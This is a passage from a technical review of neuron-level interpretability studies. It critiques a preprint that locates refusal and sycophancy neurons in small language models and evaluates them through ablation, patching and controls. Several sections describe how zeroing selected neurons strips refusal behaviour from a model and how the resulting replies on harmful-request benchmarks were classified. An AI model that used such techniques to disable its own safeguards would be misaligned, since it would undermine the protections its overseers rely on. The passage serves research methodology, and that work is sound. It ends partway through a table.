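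For Qwen3-4B, the team kept only pairs in which at least one neuron moved the gap by more than 0.5. This excludes noise, but it also excludes any pair of neurons that can substitute for each other, because removing either one alone has little effect. Testing pairs can also miss larger groups. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce "No", removing one or two of them changes nothing, and only removing all three reveals their effect.

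The effects of larger groups added up less well. When the team split the 50 refusal neurons by the sign of their coupling and removed both parts together, the effect was within 12.6% of the sum of the separate effects. That is still fairly close, but the deviation is several times the 2.2% average for pairs.

They also checked whether pairwise interactions explain the mismatch between predicted and measured effects. Over 16 prompts, the sum of the interactions correlated with the mismatch at only 0.18 on Qwen3-4B and 0.20 on Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the interactions are mostly noise. But with only 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so pairwise interactions could still explain a good part of the excess on Llama.

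### The sycophancy staircase

Liu, Li and Wu removed sycophancy neurons from Qwen3.5-2B one after another and counted how many of 16 false claims the model still corrected. The count fell in steps rather than smoothly. With 0 to 5 neurons removed, it was 14, 13, 9, 9, 9 and 4, and it stayed at 4 up to the tenth neuron. Removing only the first neuron flipped the model's response to one prompt, and removing only the second flipped two, but removing both flipped five. The team describes the circuit as cooperative and the steps as a phase transition.

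The steps may have a simpler explanation, because the number of corrections changes only when a gap crosses zero. The London prompt has a gap of 1.24 on this model. If two neurons each contribute 0.7 to it, removing either one leaves a gap of 0.54 and the answer stays "No". Removing both leaves −0.16 and flips the answer, even though their effects on the gap simply add. A model with many prompts whose gaps are near zero will show steps like these without any cooperation between neurons.

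The two neurons could still cooperate, because they are in different layers and removing the earlier one can change the activation of the later one. Publishing the gap for each prompt after each removal would distinguish the two explanations. The data must exist, since every count came from runs of the model.

The repeat tests don't resolve the question, because their figures can't come from the same measurements as the staircase. The team reran the experiment five times, each time on a random 8 of the 16 prompts, and reports averages of 5.6 corrections at the start, 1.8 after ablating two neurons and 0 after ablating five. If the model corrects 14 of 16 claims at the start, any 8 of them must include at least 6 corrections, so the average can't be 5.6. And if 4 corrections remain after ablating five neurons, five random sets of 8 would almost certainly include some of them.

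Another table in the preprint gives the starting count as 12 of 16, which would allow an average of 5.6. Removing ten of the neurons eliminated corrections on 200 other false-premise prompts, which further supports the general finding that a few neurons strongly affect corrections on this small model. The exact positions and heights of the steps are much less certain.

### When an important neuron has a small effect

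A large ablation effect shows that part of the gap depended on the removed neurons. A small one is harder to interpret, because the neurons' effects may have cancelled each other out or other parts of the model may have compensated for their removal.

Cancellation is the easiest to check. If one neuron adds 2.0 to the gap and another subtracts 1.9, removing both changes the gap by only 0.1. A researcher can calculate c × a for each neuron on the original prompt, group the neurons by the sign of the result and remove each group separately.

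Redundancy is harder to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the right name. Removing all three changed the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

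Their method looks for backups as follows:

1. Remove a candidate from the intact model and measure the effect.
2. Remove the known components, then remove the candidate as well, and measure its additional effect.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

A documented backup ranked above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% under the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. Signed importance is such a measurement, so it can't reliably find backups. Their experiments concern attention heads, so finding out whether feed-forward neurons have similarly clear backups would take a separate test.

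Self-repair occurs when later parts of a network offset the loss of an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* brought this to wide attention in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though later layers also lost an input. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the most likely token's score lowered it less.

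Rushing and Nanda measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many late heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

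After a head was removed, the final normalisation alone restored roughly 30% of its direct effect on average. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit of 15 and removing it raises the scale by 2%, the larger scale adds back about 0.3, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. In one head that the paper examined closely, zero ablation increased the scale on every token in the sample, while resampling increased it on 91% of tokens. The paper recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

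This problem should be smaller for a logit gap, because scaling up by 2% adds only 2% to the remaining gap, or about 0.02 for a gap of 1.24.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual feed-forward neurons in the last layer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They concluded that self-repair as a whole was too noisy to have a single explanation.

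*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most of the apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried 53–57% of each model's preference for the right answer. They then changed these neurons' activations gradually. The contributions of other components changed roughly in a straight line, and 68 of the 81 components they tested had a slope clearly different from zero. If these components had switched on to compensate for a loss, their contributions should have stayed constant and then jumped. Most of them opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and opposed them less as the main signal weakened.

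Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this study. The earlier figure of 30% may differ because the intervention here swaps a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the 81 components because their output vectors promoted or suppressed words about truth. But the account fits the corrections that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found in ordinary runs.

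For the 50 refusal neurons on Qwen3-4B, self-repair by later layers seems to be slight, since the measured change in the projection nearly equalled the prediction. On Llama-3.2-3B, the measured change was larger than predicted. The concern that ablation hides neurons' importance is more serious for behaviours it didn't change, such as language choice. Removing 200 language neurons had no effect, which shows that the model can work without them, but they may still contribute when they are present.

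To look for compensation, a researcher could remove the chosen neurons, run the same prompts again and compare c × a for every remaining neuron with its value in the intact run. For 16 prompts, this takes only 16 more passes. Neurons whose support for the original answer has grown may be backups, and removing them along with the first group would show whether the behaviour depends on the two groups together.

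## Testing whether the located neurons are causal

The logit gap falls after ablation, which shows that it depends partly on the removed neurons. Researchers usually want to claim more, such as that the neurons can produce the behaviour, that they explain why changing the prompt changed the behaviour, or that no other neurons would do as well. Each claim needs its own test, and most of the tests need a control.

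### Ablation, patching and restoration

Liu, Li and Wu ran three interventions on the 50 refusal neurons of Qwen3-4B:

1. To test necessity, they set the neurons to zero on harmful prompts. If the gap falls substantially, they call the neurons necessary.
2. To test sufficiency, they record the neurons' activations on a harmful prompt and write them into a run on a harmless one. If the model then refuses the harmless request, they call the neurons sufficient.
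3. To test restoration, they run the altered version of a harmful prompt, which has a smaller gap, and set the neurons back to their activations from the original version. If the gap returns, the neurons account for the effect of altering the prompt.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablating the 50 neurons | gap falls by 64% |
| Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers | gap changes by +0.2% |
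| Ablating 50 random neurons from early layers | gap changes by −0.7% |
| Patching from harmful to harmless prompts | 89.5% of the gap explained |
| Harmless prompts flipped to refusal | 6 of 6 |
| Restoring the neurons on altered prompts | 107.7% of the gap restored |

The percentages have different denominators, so a higher one doesn't mean a stronger result. The 64% is a share of the gap on harmful prompts, while the 89.5% is presumably a share of the difference between the gaps on harmful and harmless prompts. For example, if the gap is 10 on a harmful prompt and −6 on a harmless one, a patch that raises the −6 to 8.3 closes 89.5% of the 16-point difference and flips the answer.

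The neurons are "necessary" only for the gap to reach its full size. The 64% drop leaves more than a third of the gap in place, so it stays positive without them. The patch shows that the 50 neurons are "sufficient" to change the answer while attention and the other 350,158 neurons go on processing a harmless prompt. It doesn't show that they could produce a refusal without the rest of the network.

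Even so, the flips are persuasive evidence, because damage to the model can shrink a gap but is much less likely to create a preference for refusing where there was none. Six prompts are very few, though, and with 6 successes out of 6 the 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 54%. The preprint is also unclear about the direction of the patch. Its text attributes the flips to the patch from harmful to harmless prompts, but its table lists them separately as "reverse patching".

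For restoration, the natural measure is the share of the lost gap that returns:

restored share = (patched gap − altered gap) / (original gap − altered gap)

Liu, Li and Wu describe the 107.7% as a share of the original gap rather than of the gap lost by altering the prompt, which could make it much less informative. Suppose altering the prompt lowers the gap from 10 to 9. A patch that did nothing would then score 90% as a share of the original gap, though it restored none of the lost gap. Publishing the gaps for the original prompt, the altered prompt and the altered prompt with the patch would remove the ambiguity.

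If 107.7% is the located neurons' share of the lost gap, the rest of the network must have raised the gap by a net 7.7% of that loss. Liu, Li and Wu call this near-complete causal closure, but a small net effect can result from large opposing ones. For example, attention heads could have lowered the gap by 40% of the loss while other neurons raised it by 48%.

A high restored share is also partly a result of how the neurons are selected. Restoring a neuron directly changes the gap by −c × Δa, its score with the sign reversed, so perturbation probing selects the neurons that should do best in this test. The test is still worthwhile because it includes the responses of later layers, which the score leaves out.

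The five invented neurons show how restoration can mislead. Their gap was 6.18 on the London prompt and 2.52 on the Paris prompt, a drop of 3.66. Setting A, B and C back to their London values during the Paris run adds 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.5, which restores 96% of the lost gap. Yet C is unnecessary on the London prompt because it is inactive there. The search also missed E, which contributes 3.0 to the gap on both prompts. Removing A, B and C from the London run lowers the gap by only 3.2, or 52%, and the model still answers "No".

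Restoration therefore accounts for the effect of changing the prompt, not for the whole behaviour.

Patching can also find neurons that ablation misses because, like C, they are silent on the original prompt. For any language neurons that are silent on English prompts, patching in their activations from a Chinese prompt would be a better test than ablating them. Liu, Li and Wu's stronger check on the maths neurons was amplification, which also misses silent neurons because doubling zero gives zero.

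### Random controls

The random sets rule out the possibility that zeroing any 50 neurons disturbs the network enough to shrink the gap, but they are a weak control. Most neurons contribute almost nothing to any particular gap, so even a fairly poor ranking would do better than chance. A stronger control would zero neurons that are just as active as the selected ones but have low coupling. If that also shrank the gap, the cause would probably be general disruption.

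Random sets should also match the selected set layer by layer. Fifty neurons drawn evenly from layers 29 to 35 would include about seven from each, whereas eight of the top 20 refusal neurons are in the last layer. Liu, Li and Wu matched the number in each layer in a separate test. They report that the gap changed by no more than 1%, and the projection by less than 0.9, even with 1,000 random neurons. Their table lists +4.2 for those 1,000 neurons, which is outside both limits. This discrepancy barely affects the conclusion, because removing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons lowered the gap by 120%.

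One random set is also too few. On the 200 HarmBench prompts, 50 random neurons raised the gap by 0.2%, with an interval of 0.1% to 0.4%. That interval covers the variation between prompts, but not between random sets. If a researcher draws n random sets and none has as large an effect as the selected one, the probability of that by chance is 1 / (n + 1). Nineteen sets would be enough for the usual 5% threshold, which with 16 prompts would take 304 short runs.

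The preprint lists random controls for ablation but none for patching or restoration. Patching and restoration need controls too, because copying activations between runs can change an answer for more than one reason.

### Held-out prompts and specific content

The refusal neurons had nearly as large an effect on the held-out HarmBench prompts as on the original 16. That doesn't show what they respond to, because a neuron that contributes the same amount on every prompt would also have a similar effect on both sets.

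Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of such a group. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons according to how much zeroing them hurt. The group passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing it lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.
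- The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly.
- On ten new questions, the same group lowered the preference by 24%.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, differing from their average by about 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.5. The model needed the signal, but there was no sign that it contained anything about the particular question.

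Neuron E is of this kind, and its score of zero shows that perturbation probing offers some protection against constant neurons, though the protection is incomplete. A neuron with a coupling of 1 whose activation falls from 10 to 9 scores −1, but zeroing it lowers the gap by 10, and nine-tenths of that effect is unrelated to the difference between the prompts.

To separate the two parts, a researcher can replace the activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros. If the refusal neurons distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, values from other refused prompts should have little effect, while values from harmless prompts should have a large one. The patching result for Qwen3-4B suggests that the neurons do make this distinction, since copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones had a large effect.

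Specificity also requires that removing the neurons leaves other behaviours unchanged. In the nine models that Liu, Li and Wu compared, the behavioural directions for refusal and sycophancy had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and 1 identical ones. A neuron that pushes along one direction will therefore often push somewhat along the other. A simple test would be to remove each behaviour's list of neurons separately and measure the gaps for both behaviours.

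Liu, Li and Wu looked for shared neurons in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and found 26 that appeared on more than one of the lists for sycophancy, tool use and code generation. Removing all 26 affected none of the three behaviours. They conclude that shared neurons are peripheral and that each behaviour has its own causal neurons. The evidence is weak for sycophancy, because removing even 200 neurons lowered that model's gap by only 5%, so removing 26 would be unlikely to show an effect.

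### The selector audit

Liu, Li and Wu ranked the neurons separately on two random halves of their prompts, and the lists shared 47 of 50 neurons. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts, but the same neurons could rank highest every time without having any causal role.

In their July 2026 audit, Eswar and colleagues tested how well stability predicts causal importance. They studied rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward step. They removed a row by setting all its weights to zero, without retraining the model. Most of these rows are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used here, but zeroing a row that produces a neuron's gate reading or input reading sets the neuron's activation to zero, which is the same as ablating the neuron. Among the top 1% of rows for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, 78% produced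 a gate or input reading.

The audit compares seven ways of selecting rows. Four are baselines: random choice, the size of the weights, Wanda (which multiplies weights by typical input sizes) and mean activation. The other three are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients and a consensus of the two. In five base models, Eswar and colleagues removed the rows that each method ranked lowest and, separately, those it ranked highest. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

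The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Stability is the correlation between rankings based on 8 sample texts and rankings based on 128. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.6.

| Method | Stability | Perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
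| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable methods classed some rows as dispensable that the model couldn't work without. Eswar and colleagues explain that these methods' scores depend mostly on the weights or on the overall size of activations, which hardly change from one text to another. Less stable methods weren't always better, though. LRP was the least stable of the five and did worse than integrated gradients.

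Signed importance also has a factor, the neuron's coupling, that depends only on the weights. It is identical for both halves of the prompts, so part of the agreement on 47 neurons is automatic. Running the same split on the language neurons would show whether a list of readouts is equally stable. If it is, stability can't help distinguish causal neurons from readouts. The evidence that the refusal neurons are causal therefore has to come from the interventions.

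In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to score how much each row favoured complying with harmful prompts, lowered the scores of rows that matter for language in general, and zeroed the top-ranked rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows chosen by mean activation lowered the refusal rate for hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%, despite that method's stability.

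To check whether the particular rows mattered or only the layers they were in, the team zeroed random rows with the same number in each layer. These are the refusal rates for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, with the control averaged over three random draws:

| Type of prompt | Selected rows | Layer-matched random rows | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
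| Adult | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

The gains of 0.46 to 0.77 are too large to be due to chance, but at least one is larger than the improvement over the original model. Removing random rows reduced refusal of hate prompts from 0.488 to 0.274, so the gain of 0.54 over random removal is a gain of only about 0.33 over the original model. For medical and legal prompts, the team had to zero 10% of all rows, which reduced the model's score on school maths problems to zero. Those refusals therefore came from a badly damaged model, although zeroing as many random rows produced almost no refusals.

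Eswar and colleagues claim only that the selected rows are sufficient and specific. They chose not to test necessity, and they warn that anyone who presents a method's top-ranked rows as the mechanism would also need to show necessity. Liu, Li and Wu did test how ablation affects the behaviour itself, so their evidence on this point goes further than the audit's.

### Faithfulness and completeness

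Patching tests whether a few neurons can change an answer while the rest of the network works normally. A more demanding test is to ablate the other neurons and check whether those few can maintain the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use two standard scores for this. In the formulas, m is the measure of the behaviour, here the logit gap, and "none" means that all the candidate neurons are ablated.

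faithfulness = [m(only the chosen neurons intact) − m(none)] / [m(whole model) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except the chosen neurons intact) − m(none)] / [m(whole model) − m(none)]

A perfect set of neurons has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, meaning none of the behaviour remains without it. Arora and colleagues came close to both scores with about 200 feed-forward neurons in their study of subject-verb agreement. They measured the scores on sentence pairs they had not used to select the neurons.

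Both scores depend on what "ablated" means. Arora and colleagues set neurons to their average activation. Suppose the five invented neurons are the only candidates and the chosen set is A, B and C:

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the London and Paris values | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Zero | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The set looks nearly perfect when activations are replaced with averages, because E keeps its full contribution whether or not it is in the set. Replacing them with zeros instead shows that almost half of the gap depends on neurons outside the set. Averages are therefore suitable for measuring what distinguishes two prompts, while zeros also include the effect of what the prompts have in common.

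In this example, the two scores add up to 1 because the neurons' effects are additive. The scores provide separate information when neurons can replace one another. If either of two groups can produce "No" alone, keeping only one group gives a faithfulness of 1, but removing that group leaves the other in place, so completeness is also 1 instead of 0.

Liu, Li and Wu report neither faithfulness nor completeness. Their ablation result is closest to completeness, and a drop of 64% would correspond to a score of 0.36 if zeroing every feed-forward neuron brought the gap to exactly zero. Measuring faithfulness would require ablating all the neurons except the 50. That would probably break the model, so a fairer test would ablate only the other neurons in the same layers.

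*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar ideas into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the chosen part and the whole model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the chosen part is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the original model.
- Minimality: every connection in the chosen part should make a significant difference, after correction for the number of connections tested.

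The independence test would be easy to run on the refusal neurons, since it needs only the gap on each prompt before and after ablation. If the prompts that the model refused most firmly before ablation still have the largest gaps afterwards, the remaining network still contains information about which requests to refuse. A minimality test would show whether all 50 neurons on the list are necessary.

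### More than one possible set

Even if a set of neurons passes every test, other sets may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The networks were small and had learned toy tasks, which made it possible to list all the candidates.

Yavuz looked for alternatives in real language models, starting from a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they had when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer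 for 28 of 32 combinations of question and model, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that shifted the preference contained between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each shift the preference on their own. Such cases were more frequent when the model was unsure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results and calls this pattern exploratory. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so other subsets that shift the preference may exist among the rest.

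Eswar and colleagues found something similar for refusal. The top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3–6%, yet removing either set increased refusal. The corresponding neurons may overlap more, because one method could pick the row for a neuron's gate reading and the other the row for its input reading, and removing either row silences the neuron. The result also concerns rows that favour compliance, whereas Liu, Li and Wu removed neurons that support refusal. The result is therefore a reason to look for alternatives to their 50 neurons, but it doesn't prove that any exist.

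A quick check using the existing ranking would be to remove the neurons ranked 51st to 100th while leaving the top 50 in place. If the gap fell by nearly as much as it does without the top 50, refusal would depend on more than one set of neurons, and it would be wrong to call either set "the refusal circuit".

Different analysis choices can also produce different circuits from the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied 15,840 combinations of defensible settings to GPT-2 Small on the task of working out who received an object. About half yielded a circuit, and a typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers (41% of results), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28%). Even when the most influential setting, the measure of performance, was held fixed, 59% of pairs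 led to different conclusions.

The circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random ones would, so they were not arbitrary. Mahale studied one model and one task, and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. Researchers using perturbation probing face similar choices, including the tokens, the prompt change, the replacement value and the length of the list. The earlier advice to try several prompt changes and keep the neurons that recur applies to all of these choices.

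### Patches that create their own effect

Patching can make an answer depend on a part of the network that does not normally influence it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this for patches along a direction in the activations, which combines many neurons. Suppose neuron P's activation differs by 4 between two prompts but has no effect on the answer, while neuron Q affects the answer but has the same activation on both prompts. Patching along the direction that weights P and Q equally changes each neuron's activation by 2, and the change in Q may then change the answer.

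In the paper's own example, patching one such direction lowered the preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole feed-forward layer, which contains that direction, raised it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that such a patch need not be larger than the natural difference between the prompts, as in the example of P and Q. Checking that the activations keep a normal size therefore doesn't detect the problem.

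Perturbation probing avoids this error in its patching tests because it copies whole neurons, so it would change P by 4 and leave Q alone. But copying 50 neurons while leaving thousands of others in the same layers unchanged can still exaggerate the effect of the 50. If some of the others normally respond to the 50 by counteracting their effect, the patch omits that response.

A researcher can use a comparison from *Whose Effect Is It?*, which is to patch every neuron in the same layers and see whether the gap moves about as far as it did after patching only the 50. If it moves much less, that would suggest that the effect of the 50 doesn't occur in ordinary runs. This would be a reason for caution, but not proof, since even the direction that the 2023 paper accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at the same point. Some researchers also argue that effects through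 normally dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

Patches can disrupt an answer without transferring the intended information. When Yavuz gave the 12 selected neurons activations from an unrelated two-step question, the preference for the right answer typically fell by 85–92% in the three models. So part of the shift towards "Simba" probably came from disrupting "Scar". For the refusal neurons, the equivalent control is to patch activations from one harmless prompt into another. If that also produced refusals, the 6 flips out of 6 would be weak evidence that the patches transferred information about harmful content.

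Zero ablation is the most prone to such problems because it risks putting the network in unnatural states. Eswar and colleagues address this risk by comparing equal amounts of zeroing and by checking that the edited model still handles harmless prompts and ordinary text. Both checks are useful, but equal amounts of zeroing may not disrupt the network equally, since removing highly active neurons disturbs it more than removing less active ones.

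### A checklist

| Test | Control | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neurons on the original prompts | At least 19 random sets with the same number in each layer, and equally active neurons with low coupling | The controls lower the gap as much |
| Replace their activations with values from prompts that get the opposite answer | Values from prompts that get the same answer | The gap changes no more than in the control |
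| Patch them into the contrasting prompt | Random neurons, and the same neurons with values from another prompt of the contrasting kind | The controls move the gap as far |
| Restore them on the altered prompt | Random neurons with the same number in each layer | Most of the lost gap stays lost |
| Repeat the interventions on held-out prompts | Random sets on the same prompts | The effect shrinks to that of the random sets |
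| Measure the gaps for other behaviours after ablation | Neurons found for those behaviours | Unrelated gaps fall as far as the target gap, so the neurons are not specific |
| Ablate the next-ranked neurons and leave the chosen ones in place | Random sets of the same size | The gap falls as far as without the chosen neurons, so the set is not unique |

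## From a smaller logit gap to changed behaviour

A smaller logit gap does not necessarily change a model's answers. When Liu, Li and Wu removed 200 sycophancy neurons from Llama-3.2-3B, the gap between "No" and "Yes" on 16 false claims fell by 30%, but the model still preferred "No" and corrected all 16.

The gap also fell in eight other models, by between 5% and 81%, but the preprint's table doesn't show how many claims those models corrected afterwards. The preprint calls the result "sycophancy suppression", although a smaller gap brings a model closer to agreeing with the false claim.

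The replies can also change while the gap keeps its sign. Removing the 50 refusal neurons from Qwen3-4B changed most of the replies to the original 16 prompts. But it only roughly halved the gap, so refusal tokens still scored higher on average than tokens that begin an offer to help. This can happen because the gap compares only two sets of tokens, and the model may begin with a token from neither. If "I" has a logit of 18, "Sure" has 14 and some third word has 19, the gap is +4 but the reply opens with the third word. To find out what an ablation did to the behaviour, someone has to read the replies and classify them.

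### What the model wrote without its refusal neurons

Liu, Li and Wu removed the 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B and then generated replies to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They labelled each reply as formulaic refusal, warning without compliance, unclear, or compliance. They report that the format of the reply changed for 80% of the prompts, although the changes they list add up to slightly less.

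| Change after ablation | Replies | Share of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulaic refusal became a warning | 296 | 57% |
| Refusal became unclear | 96 | 18% |
| Refusal became compliance with a disclaimer | 3 | 0.6% |
| Wording of a suicide-related reply became firmer | 7 | 1.3% |
| Total | 402 | 77% |

At 80%, about 416 replies would have changed, so some 14 are missing from the list.

In the preprint's examples of the largest group, the intact model's response starts with a sentence refusing to help, followed by one calling the activity illegal and unethical. The ablated model's response leaves out the first sentence, starts with the second and adds a remark about legal consequences, but it still contains nothing that the user could act on.

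The 96 unclear replies matter more for safety, and Liu, Li and Wu call them more concerning than the warnings. Some begin to produce what the user asked for, such as the title and opening of an article, before changing course. If all 96 had ended in compliance, the compliance rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%. The true rate is probably far below this upper limit, but the claim of near-zero compliance depends on how these replies continue.

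The labels depend closely on wording. The seven firmer replies changed from "I am unable to" to "I cannot", which the preprint counts as a change from unclear to refusal and describes as an improvement. Most readers would call both refusals, and elsewhere in the same table, a reply that opens with "I'm unable to assist" counts as a refusal.

### Why one table reports 12 flips out of 14

Another table in the preprint seems to contradict the AdvBench result. The intact model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. The table lists 12 of those 14 (86%) as flipping to compliance after the team removed the same 50 neurons, compared with 0.6% on AdvBench.

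The likely reason is that this table has only two labels. If every reply without the refusal formula counts as compliance, the warnings and unclear replies on AdvBench count too, and the rate there rises from 0.6% to 76%. A rate of 86% on only 14 prompts is compatible with that. The preprint doesn't describe how these replies were classified, so this explanation is an inference, but a result on Llama-3.2-3B supports it. When the team removed 1,000 neurons from that model, they counted all 12 previously refused prompts as flips, although about half of the replies were garbled and wouldn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

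Classifiers that look for stock phrases often make this mistake. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared one with human labels for the replies to 50 harmful instructions. The classifier recognised every reply that wasn't a refusal but only 36% of the refusals. A language model trained to judge safety recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other replies. A phrase-based classifier would do especially badly on Qwen3-4B after ablation, because the ablation removes the phrases the classifier looks for.

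Even careful readers need a rule for classifying replies that combine a disclaimer with an answer. The three AdvBench replies that the preprint labels as compliance all contain disclaimers, and the one it prints calls the request illegal and unethical. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by usable harmful content is compliance, while a reply on the topic without usable details is a refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a category of partial refusal, which includes compliance with a disclaimer. The same three replies could therefore count as compliance, refusal or partial refusal.

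Reply length also matters, and the team generated only 60 tokens per reply in the test with 14 prompts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 31 replies that opened as if the model would comply and then declined. The refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in all but one case. Sixty tokens would therefore reveal most late refusals, but could miss the help in a reply that starts with a warning.

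A sound classification would record separately whether the reply uses a stock refusal phrase and whether it gives substantive help. People should also check a sample of the labels, particularly the mixed cases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic classifier agreed with the majority of three human readers on 89.5% of replies to 450 prompts. Most disagreements were over partial compliance.

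### A refusal template or safety knowledge

Liu, Li and Wu conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. The AdvBench replies support this for most prompts, since the model usually dropped a sentence but still objected. But a search based on the opening word may have missed other neurons that control the decision to refuse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured more directly the difference between how a model words its reply and whether it refuses. They studied ten models that accept both images and text, found between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each, and set these neurons to their average activation on harmless requests. They then searched the replies to 200 text questions for 17 refusal phrases, and separately had GPT-4o judge whether the model had refused, counting warnings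 with no usable content as refusals.

On Qwen3.5-9B, refusal fell by 30.5 percentage points when measured by the phrases but by only 7.5 when measured by the judge, so most of the effect was on phrasing. On Qwen3-VL-2B the two falls were nearly equal, at 22.5 and 21 points, so the ablation changed the decision itself. The result for Gemma-4-31B depended on the prompts. On the first set of questions, the fall measured by the judge was less than a tenth of the fall measured by the phrases, but on a second set of 472 it was almost as large. These neurons were selected by a different method, but the results show that a finding about phrasing on one model and one set of prompts may not hold for others.

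Liu, Li and Wu describe three layers of safety. Formulaic refusals disappear when 50 neurons are removed. Warnings about harm then replace them, and persist even when 500 neurons are removed. When more than 200 are removed, the model also argues against harmful premises from factual knowledge, which Liu, Li and Wu call "indestructible" under all tested conditions. They attribute the warnings to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. But the warnings could equally come from later safety training, since the intact model already gives them after its refusal formula. Comparing Qwen3-4B with its base version, which has not had that training, would help to settle this.

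Other results in the preprint also seem to conflict with its claim that the deeper layers can't be removed. When 1,000 neurons were removed from Qwen3-4B, the preprint counted all 14 prompts as flips to compliance. An appendix reports that a Qwen model complied with 15 of 16 prompts after another large set was removed. These results are consistent with the three layers if the labels also count warnings as compliance. Otherwise, the safety underneath the template is much less robust than the preprint claims. Aggregate counts from one consistent set of labels would resolve this without publishing any harmful text.

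### Two opposite effects on sycophancy

The sycophancy experiments on Qwen3.5-2B test two situations. In the first, the user states something false and the model should correct it. In the second, the model has answered a question correctly, and the user replies, "Are you sure? I think" followed by a wrong answer. The model should keep its original answer.

| Model | Intervention | Test | Before | After |
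|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Remove 10 neurons | Corrects false premise (200 prompts) | 51.5% | 0% |
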